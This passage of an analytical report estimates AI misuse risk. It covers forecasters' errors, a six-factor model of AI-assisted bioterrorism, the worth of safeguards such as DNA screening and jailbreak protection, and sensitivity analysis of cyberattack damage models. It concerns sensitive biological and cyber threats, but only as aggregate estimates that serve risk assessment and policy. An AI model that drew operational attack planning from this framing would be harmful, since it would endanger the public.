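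In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The trial gives a developer better evidence than a test score does about how novices perform in a laboratory, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much a current model could help.

### Forecasts of what models can do

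By contrast, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. In an earlier study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and most expected it after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The mistake matters because the experts thought this ability would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic about fivefold.

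Researchers have since scored other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament to have known answers. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, made predictions for 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* each report one LEAP wave with forecasts for 2026.

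| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance from experts, 2.3% from superforecasters | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to High in 2025 | 30% chance | Happened |
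| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

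The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. But most of their large errors were underestimates, including the two most clearly relevant to misuse, on Cybench and on OpenAI's rating. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. However, OpenAI's rating was partly a judgement about risk, so it doesn't show that novices can actually make such a weapon.

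Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

Even estimates based on measured trends can go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and two newer models have since done much better than the revised trend. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. A one-year projection from the November estimate would therefore be too low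 by a factor of about two, and a two-year projection by a factor of more than four.

The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

A developer can avoid some of this error by testing a finished model instead of forecasting its scores. But measuring how much the model helps people takes much longer. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests,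 at least for releases that a company can reverse. If a model's weights are downloadable, a trial that finishes after release comes too late for the company to reverse it.

Multiplying every risk estimate by a fixed correction would therefore be a mistake. The engineering failures in the previous section were a reason to repeat the test with an estimate about four times as high. The trial is a reason to also repeat it with the estimated help to novices about a fifth as large. If a developer has forecast a future model's capability and guessed how much that capability helps novices, the errors in the two estimates may partly cancel, but the developer can't count on this.

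### What disagreement reveals about error

As with the teams that assessed the ammonia plant, the size of the disagreement means that some of the errors must be at least a certain size. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Whatever the true risk is, at least a quarter of the forecasters are wrong by a factor of 14 or more. The midpoint between the two figures on a multiplicative scale is about 0.07%, which is 14 times the lower figure and a fourteenth of the higher one. If the true risk is above 0.07%, the lowest quarter of forecasts are too low by at least that factor, and if it is below, the highest quarter are too high by at least as much.

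The high estimates matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. The upper quarter of forecasters gave at least 3.3 times the median. If every forecaster is equally credible, this spread implies an error factor of about 19 on a lognormal curve, so the factor of 10 from the engineering cases looks too small for estimates of the total outbreak risk. Forecasters disagreed much more on the low side, where the bottom quarter gave at most a sixtieth of the median. But if the true risk is below the median, the case for release is only stronger.

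Disagreement between experts also adds to each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across LEAP's questions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's forecast. If this also holds for the logarithm of a risk estimate, a single expert's interval includes only half of the variance. An error factor of 10 for one expert would then become about 26 for the whole panel. With a break-even factor of 5, the chance of reversal would rise from 12.5% to 21%.

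Disagreement between forecasters can't measure an error they all share. In the Active Site survey, the superforecasters' median for success with AI was 16% and the virologists' was 40%. These differ by a factor of 2.5, so at least one group had to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.6. The actual errors were larger, ranging from a factor of three for the closest group to nearly eight for the furthest, because all the groups erred in the same direction. Forecasts about virology troubleshooting had the same problem, since most participants agreed that AI would not match the top team until after 2030.

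Forecasters can come to agree more closely without becoming more accurate. In the second Active Site survey, their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together after they had seen both the trial's result and each other's predictions. The trial gave them real evidence, but they may also have copied one another.

The best short-term forecasters have not agreed about long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 scored questions and beliefs about long-term dangers. The 15 most accurate forecasters of the Active Site trial gave a lower median for outbreak risk, 0.18%, but the middle half of their estimates still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range.

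### The argument that such estimates are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. Nothing similar has happened before, so these probabilities can't be calculated from past cases. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by combining records of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and those in the tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

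A good forecasting record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that the better forecaster would come out ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons to expect that forecasters share an upward bias, which averaging their estimates wouldn't remove. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or start making forecasts about it. Some scoring rules also penalize forecasters far more for calling a disaster impossible than for overstating its chance.

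They also argue that when a government limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the release of open models, it owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that an unexplained guess doesn't provide one. They conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible, rather than restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers.

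Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Englander agreed that policies should suit a range of estimates, but added that they should also help if the risk is high.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, objects that the critics also rely on estimates but leave them unstated. Claiming that restrictions would increase the risk raises the question of how much, and a policy that suits a range of estimates needs a stated range. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, also values probabilities because they show how people respond to new evidence. For example, two people who disagree about the risk can say in advance how much a major AI-enabled cyberattack would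 change their estimates.

The critics are persuasive about extinction. There is no good way to check whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth, and a policy that depends on the difference has a weak basis. But those who replied to them are right that this doesn't favour release over restriction. A decision to do nothing also relies on a view about the risk, even if nobody has put a number on it.

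The argument is weaker when applied to misuse of a particular model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and that people can usefully predict measurable AI milestones. Researchers can also measure and correct some parts of a misuse estimate, as the Active Site trial did, but they cannot do this for the number of people who will attempt an attack.

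Even very unreliable estimates can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a release would raise the yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by a tenth of its current level. If that level is 0.005%, the added expected harm is $5 million a year. If it is 1%, the added harm is $1 billion a year. A developer that expected $5 billion of yearly benefit would release the model on either estimate. If the benefit were only $100 million, the developer would release the model on the low estimate but restrict it on the high one.

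## A worked case: biological misuse and the choice of safeguards

A developer that knows how much a model helps novices in a laboratory still has to estimate how many deaths that help could cause. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, attempts this for one kind of attack, in which one to five people make a virus and release it to start an epidemic. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute adds an estimate of how much of such a risk safeguards could remove.

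### Six factors and a hypothetical AI system

Righetti's model multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also obtain what they need without anyone stopping them
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
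6. the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, which Righetti defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Multiplying that chance by the sixth gives the expected deaths per year. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

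Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two capability thresholds. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The scenario assumes no safeguards, because its purpose is to show what safeguards would be worth. It also assumes that AI helps far more than the Active Site trial found in 2025, when novices with AI did no better on the combined tasks than those without it.

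The table gives Righetti's central values without and with this AI system. The bottom row multiplies the rows above it by a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also avoid being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
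| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The bottom row adds up to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's published figures differ slightly because they come from a simulation that draws each factor from a range of values 100,000 times.

Six biosecurity and biology experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model. Each spent about five hours making their own estimates and could revise them after seeing everyone's answers and reasons. The next table compares their median estimates with Righetti's and gives 90% intervals in brackets.

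| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti's intervals correspond to error factors of about 8 or 9 for the probability and 16 for the deaths. The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because they had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before making their own. Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and for some factors, one person's 90% interval didn't overlap with another's.

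### Which factors have the least evidence behind them

Without AI, about three-quarters of the risk comes from people with biology PhDs. About two-thirds of the increase in risk from AI comes from science graduates, because there are over 100 times as many of them as biology PhDs. An AI system would have to help them quickly, since most would-be attackers give up early. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on an attack, about a third would spend three months and 8% would spend a year.

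Nearly half of the increase depends on an assumption that no laboratory trial could test. Righetti doubles the share of science graduates and less educated people who would try, reasoning that people who expect to succeed are more willing to try. Without the doubling, the yearly chance would rise by 0.53 percentage points instead of 0.97. One reviewer considered the same change and rejected it as too speculative.

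The original share is uncertain too. Righetti compared it with rates of other rare violence. Known attempts to assassinate US presidents come to about 0.1 per million people per year. Past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one come to about 0.01 per million science graduates. Righetti's estimate of 0.03 lies between these, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records probably miss some attempts. They include about one case involving the poison ricin every three years in the US, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was above ten a year, at least 30 times as many.

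Righetti gives a much narrower interval, from 10% to 40%, for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. This looks overconfident, because forecasters in a related survey split into two camps over whether any known virus would be suitable, with few answers in between. Righetti gave the survey little weight, partly because some respondents seemed to have misunderstood the question, and relied more on private conversations with experts.

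There is more evidence on how many people an epidemic would kill, because historians have records of natural ones. But the average depends on a few extreme cases. Most of the methods Righetti compared give an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Righetti uses 2.5 million.

### A twofold disagreement at the $100 billion level

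Righetti compares the result with a $100 billion threshold taken from OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The AI system in the scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, a value in line with US government practice, the harm comes to $105 billion, just above the threshold. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or $52.5 billion, about half the threshold. A twofold disagreement, which is small for this subject, therefore changes whether the harm counts as severe.

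A much smaller error would be enough, because the break-even factor for Righetti's estimate is 105 ÷ 100, or 1.05. Righetti gives a 90% interval of $10 billion to $1 trillion for the added harm, an error factor of 10. If the added harm is lognormally distributed, there is a 49% chance that the true figure is below $100 billion.

The value placed on a death could also decide the result. Righetti lists several lower values that may suit a worldwide epidemic better than an American value does. At $3 million per death, the 12,000 deaths amount to $36 billion. Adding economic losses, which Righetti estimates at about $0.57 million per death, would raise the original $105 billion only to $112 billion.

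The death or grave injury of thousands of people would also meet OpenAI's definition. If "thousands" means at least 1,000, Righetti's estimate of extra deaths would have to be 12 times too high for the true number to fall below that threshold, and the reviewers' estimate six times too high. The classification is therefore fairly robust to errors in the estimates under this test, but fragile under the dollar test. The tests differ because 1,000 deaths at $8.75 million each come to less than $9 billion, far below the dollar threshold.

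Both comparisons depend on reading the definition as a limit on expected harm per year, but it can also be read as the size of a single event. Every epidemic in Righetti's model would then count as severe harm, since each kills more than 10,000 people, and the developer would still need to decide what probability of an epidemic it could accept.

### Why the medians may mislead

"Expected deaths" normally means an average, but the central figures here are medians. Subtracting one median from another gives only an approximate answer. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities:

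| | Deaths without AI | Deaths with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Middle risk | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| High risk | 30,000 | 35,000 | 5,000 |
| Median | 2,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The medians differ by 12,000, but the median increase is 5,000. This mismatch can't happen with means, because the difference between two means always equals the mean increase.

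The approximation is probably good for Righetti's figures. The two scenarios share most of their factors, so a simulated world will usually have about seven times as many deaths with AI as without it. The reviewers' figures are less consistent. Their median probability rises sixfold but their median deaths only fourfold, even though nothing in the scenario makes epidemics less deadly. If deaths had also risen sixfold, the increase would have been 10,000, worth $88 billion.

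The six experts' answers show the problem more clearly. Their median probability triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while their median estimate of deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. Taken literally, the extra 2,000 deaths would be worth $17.5 billion. If deaths had tripled too, the increase would again have been 10,000. The median answers to different questions can come from different people, so there may be no single expert who held the views that the medians suggest in combination. The reviewers' figure of 6,000 is best treated as a rough sign that they expected a smaller increase than Righetti did.

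Using means instead of medians would change the classification. At an error factor of 10, the mean is about 2.7 times the median, so Righetti's $105 billion would become about $280 billion. If the reviewers' estimate had the same error factor, their $52.5 billion would become about $140 billion. A developer that follows the earlier advice to use means for catastrophic harm should then treat this AI system as exceeding the $100 billion level on either estimate, although the reviewers' mean is only 1.4 times that level.

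An error in the estimate would be less likely to change the classification if the AI system also helped attackers identify more dangerous viruses. Righetti estimates 52,000 expected deaths a year in that scenario, 50,000 more than without AI. Those additional deaths are valued at about $440 billion, so the estimate would have to be more than 4.4 times too high for the true figure to be below $100 billion. The six experts' median estimate was higher, at 68,000 deaths.

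### How much risk safeguards could remove

Even with a secure classification, a developer would still have to decide whether to add safeguards or withhold the model. Righetti favours targeted safeguards because they reduce misuse while preserving most of the benefits to science and medicine. To choose, the developer also needs to know how much risk each option would remove and what drawbacks it would have.

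The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates of the first quantity. They come from the 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who mostly expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. The survey asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave these answers:

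| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with a package of safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package, developers would keep the weights of leading models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters also expected these measures to reduce the risk substantially.

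The experts' baseline is twice Righetti's, partly because it includes laboratory accidents and attackers of every kind, even though it counts only larger epidemics. But the experts expected AI to raise the risk by less. Their estimate rises about fourfold when half of non-experts can make a virus, whereas Righetti's rises sevenfold after a gain of only 10 percentage points among science graduates. If the gain in Righetti's model were 50 points, with the other factors as in the AI scenario, science graduates alone would bring the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 3%.

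The package lowers the experts' estimate by 0.85 percentage points (1.25 − 0.4). This is also a difference between medians, so it is approximate. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the minimum the survey counted, the package would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, that is worth $7.4 billion a year. The table shows the result if the true reduction is larger or smaller than the estimate.

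| True reduction ÷ estimate | Deaths prevented per year | Highest yearly cost at which the package is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 85 | $0.74 billion |
| 1/5 | 170 | $1.5 billion |
| 1/2 | 425 | $3.7 billion |
| 1 | 850 | $7.4 billion |
| 2 | 1,700 | $15 billion |
| 5 | 4,250 | $37 billion |
| 10 | 8,500 | $74 billion |

### Which costs survive a tenfold error

The survey did not estimate the package's cost, so the costs below are invented. The total would have to include developers' spending, the cost of screening orders, delays to legitimate research, useful answers that models refuse to give, and the lost benefits of open weights.

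If the package cost $500 million a year, it would be worthwhile in every row of the table. The experts' estimate would have to be about 15 times too high to change that. At $2 billion, the package would still be worthwhile if the estimate were two times too high, but not if it were five times too high, since the break-even factor is 3.7.

The case for more expensive restrictions is much less secure. In the earlier invented example, limiting a model to vetted partners meant giving up $5 billion a year. If restrictions at that cost achieved the whole 0.85-point reduction, they would be worthwhile on the central estimate, but not if the true reduction was half as large. Restrictions that cost $20 billion would be worthwhile only if the true figure was at least 2.7 times the experts' estimate. Restrictions that cost $100 billion would not be worthwhile in any row of the table.

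A lower value per death reduces all these limits. At $3 million per death, the highest cost that still passes if the estimate is ten times too high falls from $740 million to $255 million, so the $500 million package would no longer pass the whole test. It would still barely pass if the estimate were five times too high.

The estimate also applies only if AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. If a developer gave that a 10% chance and expected the package to do nothing otherwise, its central estimate would already be in the table's top row. If that estimate were also ten times too high, the benefit would be $74 million a year. Safeguards would probably do some good at lower levels of capability, so assuming they do nothing there is pessimistic.

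A developer that already has the package in place might also consider withholding the model. The remaining risk of 0.4% is 0.1 points above the baseline. Even if this model caused the whole difference, withholding it would prevent about 100 deaths a year, worth $0.9 billion. A restriction that cost $5 billion would be worthwhile only if the estimate was at least 5.7 times too low.

However, the 0.1 points probably understate what AI still adds. Screening also stops attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline with screening should be lower than 0.3%. If it were 0.2%, AI would account for 0.2 of the remaining 0.4 points. AI could account for at most all 0.4 points, which would be worth $3.5 billion. Even then, the restriction would fail on the central estimate, but an error of 1.4 times would be enough to reverse the decision.

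All these figures use the minimum death toll, and epidemics could be far worse. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, every dollar value in the table would be 25 times as high. The $20 billion restriction would be worthwhile unless the estimated reduction was more than nine times too high. Withholding the model after introducing the package would prevent 2,500 deaths a year even if AI added only 0.1 points. Preventing those deaths would be valued at $22 billion, which would justify giving up $5 billion.

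A calculation that assumes the minimum death toll can therefore support a safeguard with small drawbacks, because a deadlier epidemic would only strengthen the case for it. But to rule out a restriction with large drawbacks, a developer would need to estimate the average death toll instead, including the small chance of an epidemic that kills tens of millions.

### How much of the reduction a developer can claim

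A developer can protect its own model and keep the weights closed, but it can't make its competitors do the same or require DNA suppliers to screen orders. The Belfer Center reports that safeguards on leading models in the US are mostly voluntary and that DNA screening requirements don't cover the whole private market. A developer that credits its own safeguards with the full 0.85-point reduction will overstate their value, because that reduction depends on all of these measures together.

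The developers' part of the reduction also depends on whether screening is already in place. Suppose that developers' measures and screening each cut the risk added by AI by the same proportion. Together they reduce it from 0.95 points to 0.1, about a tenth of its original level, so each alone would reduce it to about a third.

| | Risk before developers act | Risk after | Yearly value of the reduction |
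|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1.25% | 0.61% | $5.6 billion |
| Screening already required | 0.61% | 0.4% | $1.8 billion |

In this example, the same safeguards are worth three times as much without mandatory screening. If they cost developers $2 billion a year in total, they would be worthwhile without a screening law but slightly too expensive with one.

Screening could also make developers' safeguards more valuable, if models without safeguards helped attackers get past it. Screening would then do little until developers added safeguards. A developer therefore needs separate estimates of the risk with screening alone, with developers' safeguards alone and with both before applying the break-even test to its own safeguards.

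## Finding which inputs drive the decision: the case of cyberattacks

A break-even factor shows how large an error in the whole risk estimate would reverse a decision, but not which inputs could cause that error. To look for those inputs, analysts use sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording how the result changes. Cyberattacks are a good case for this method because SaferAI, a research organisation, published nine quantitative models of them in December 2025, along with many of the inputs.

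### Nine kinds of attack and four factors

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers scenarios from amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices to state agencies that spy on other governments. The expected yearly damage in each scenario is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

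One scenario is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. SaferAI's estimate without AI is 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as breaking into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and encrypting the data (80%). Even the damage is uncertain, although security companies publish figures on it. The researchers found average ransom payments for companies of all sizes ranging from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. One source reported that 30% of victims paid, while another reported 56%.

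SaferAI then asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model. It described the model's ability by the hardest task the model could solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part, and they covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, SaferAI also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five experts with different backgrounds.

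SaferAI combined the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that Righetti used for epidemics. For each draw, the simulation picked one expert at random and took every value from that expert's ranges, which preserved any tendency to give high or low answers throughout.

### Changing one input, then two, then all of them

Suppose a developer must choose between offering a model to the public and restricting it to vetted partners. Public access is worth $400 million a year more, but the developer expects it to add $1 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks, so it restricts the model. That decision is wrong if the true added damage is less than $400 million a year, or 0.4 times the estimate. The estimate is the product of three inputs, whose values are invented for this example. The last column shows the damage when one input moves across its 90% interval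 and the others stay at their estimates.

| Input | Estimate | 90% interval | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts a year | 5,000 | 1,000 to 7,500 | $200 million to $1.5 billion |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 5% to 20% | $500 million to $2 billion |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $1.25 million to $20 million | $625 million to $10 billion |

Only the number of attempts can bring the damage below $400 million on its own. Changing one input at a time is quick and easy to explain, but it misses combinations. If the chance of success and the damage per attack are both at the bottom of their intervals, the total damage is $313 million and the developer should have released the model.

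Varying two inputs together reveals such cases. With 5,000 attempts, the decision reverses whenever the chance of success multiplied by the damage per attack is below $80,000. A 5% chance and $1.6 million of damage give exactly $80,000. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to check, and checking them doesn't show how likely a bad combination is.

A simulation varies all three inputs at once. If the inputs are independent, and each half of an input's interval follows half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 17% chance that the true damage is below $400 million, which would mean the developer was wrong to restrict the model.

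### Measuring how much each input contributes

Analysts commonly rank inputs by Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the result. The basic index for an input takes three steps:

1. Hold the input at one value and average the result over all the other inputs.
2. Repeat this for the input's other possible values, which gives a set of averages.
3. Divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the result.

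Other indices measure the variance from interactions, which arises only when inputs change together. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that if the inputs are independent, all the indices add up to one, so analysts can read them as shares of the variance.

Damage per attack has the largest index in the example. It accounts for 58% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, where a product becomes a sum and the interactions disappear. In dollars, it accounts for 64%, and interactions account for most of the rest. A developer might conclude that it should study damage first. The next table shows what would happen if the developer learned that one input exactly equaled its estimate.

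| Input the developer is now sure of | Its share of the variance (logarithmic scale) | Chance that restricting was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17% |
| Extra attempts a year | 30% | 3% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 12% | 15% |
| Damage per successful attack | 58% | 20% |

Confirming the number of attempts would nearly settle the decision to restrict the model. Confirming the damage estimate would not make the decision more reliable, because most of the uncertainty is about how far damage might exceed the estimate, and higher damage only strengthens the case for restriction. If public access were worth $4 billion instead, the developer would release the model, and damage per attack would be the only input that could reverse the decision by itself. An input can also account for most of the spread in total risk without affecting the choice, as the number of attacks that would happen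 anyway often does.

Borgonovo's delta measures an input's effect on the whole distribution of results instead of its variance:

delta = ½ × the average area between the distribution of results and the distribution when the input is known

This measure is zero if knowing the input would leave the distribution unchanged, and at most one. Unlike a Sobol index, it has the same value whether the outcome is expressed in dollars or on a logarithmic scale. But it also counts changes far from the break-even point, so it can mislead a decision-maker in the same way a Sobol index can.

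Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds across all the orders in which the team could assemble. Analysts use Shapley values to divide variance among inputs that depend on each other, because Sobol indices then no longer represent shares of the variance, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out.

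SaferAI used Shapley values for a different purpose, to divide up the increase in damage that AI causes. In its multiplicative models, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its growth. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the chance of success, damage would rise sixfold. The number of attackers would account for 39% of the increase (ln 2 ÷ ln 6) and the chance of success for 61%. These shares don't measure how uncertain the estimate is. A factor that everyone agreed would triple would get a large share without adding any uncertainty.

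### No single factor explained the uncertainty

SaferAI calculated Borgonovo's delta for all four factors in its nine models and found that knowing any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty. The published percentiles for small-firm ransomware allow a rough check. They come from the AI-simulated experts and assume attackers use the best AI of October 2025. The last column is calculated as if the factors were independent and lognormal.

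| Factor | 5th to 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of the variance (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 to 58 | 16 | 27% |
| Attempts per group a year | 71 to 588 | 8 | 16% |
| Chance of success | 0.44% to 15% | 34 | 45% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million to $1.84 million | 7 | 13% |

Together, these ranges imply that the 95th percentile of yearly recovery costs is about 200 times the 5th. SaferAI's own simulation gave a ratio of about 225. Uncertainty about the chance of success contributes the most to this spread, but learning that chance exactly would still leave a 50-fold range. A developer using this model could not get a precise estimate by studying one factor, though doing so might still settle a particular decision.

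The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference is arithmetical, since a probability can't exceed 100% but a count has no upper limit. An expert who estimates the chance of success at 50% can underestimate it by a factor of two at most.

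The width of an expert's range was an unreliable sign of how much that expert disagreed with the others. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has some reason to give a wide range. SaferAI measured the correlation between this distance and the width of the range for each expert, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some answers also look like mistakes. One expert apparently ignored the value without AI and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

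### When AI models stand in for experts

For ransomware attacks on small firms, SaferAI could compare estimates from human experts with those from simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

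Multiplying these differences together can produce a gap of that size. If two of the quantities are 70% lower, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times the human figure, or 11 times lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are all 70% lower, the total is 37 times lower. The differences in the probabilities contribute far less. SaferAI asked about five of the attack's steps, and if the simulated experts' estimates were 6% lower for each, the total would fall by only a further factor of 1.4. A few very high human estimates also widened the gap by pulling the human average above the middle half of its distribution.

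A later experiment suggests that AI models are not generally cautious estimators. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz put the same ransomware questions to two panels of simulated experts, one using GPT-5.1 and the other Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives median answers for an AI model that can solve the hardest test tasks. The bottom row multiplies the two medians, so it is approximate.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
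|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group a year | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts a year | 12,000 | 8,400 | 158,000 |

GPT-5.1's total is about 30% below the human total, while Claude Opus 4.1's is 13 times higher. The written reasons don't explain the difference, because both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market. Changing the AI model shifted the first-round answers twice as much as changing the expert the model was told to imitate, so five personas on one model are a poor substitute for five independent experts.

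Lorenz and Fritz traced another gap to the wording of a question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom without making clear whether to count victims who pay nothing. In each AI panel, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), while the human experts started from $550,000. Clearer wording removed this more than threefold error. Discussion had made the error worse in one panel, where the only Claude Opus 4.1 expert to read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others were lower.

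Both models did well on questions with known answers, predicting how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tests with average errors of about 4 to 6 percentage points. But the answers were all percentages, and the simulated experts already agreed with the human experts on those, so this result gives little reason to trust the models' estimates of counts. The models' ranges were also too narrow to use as 90% intervals, since they contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

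SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers from its models. It considers the models better suited to comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. No single one of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them.

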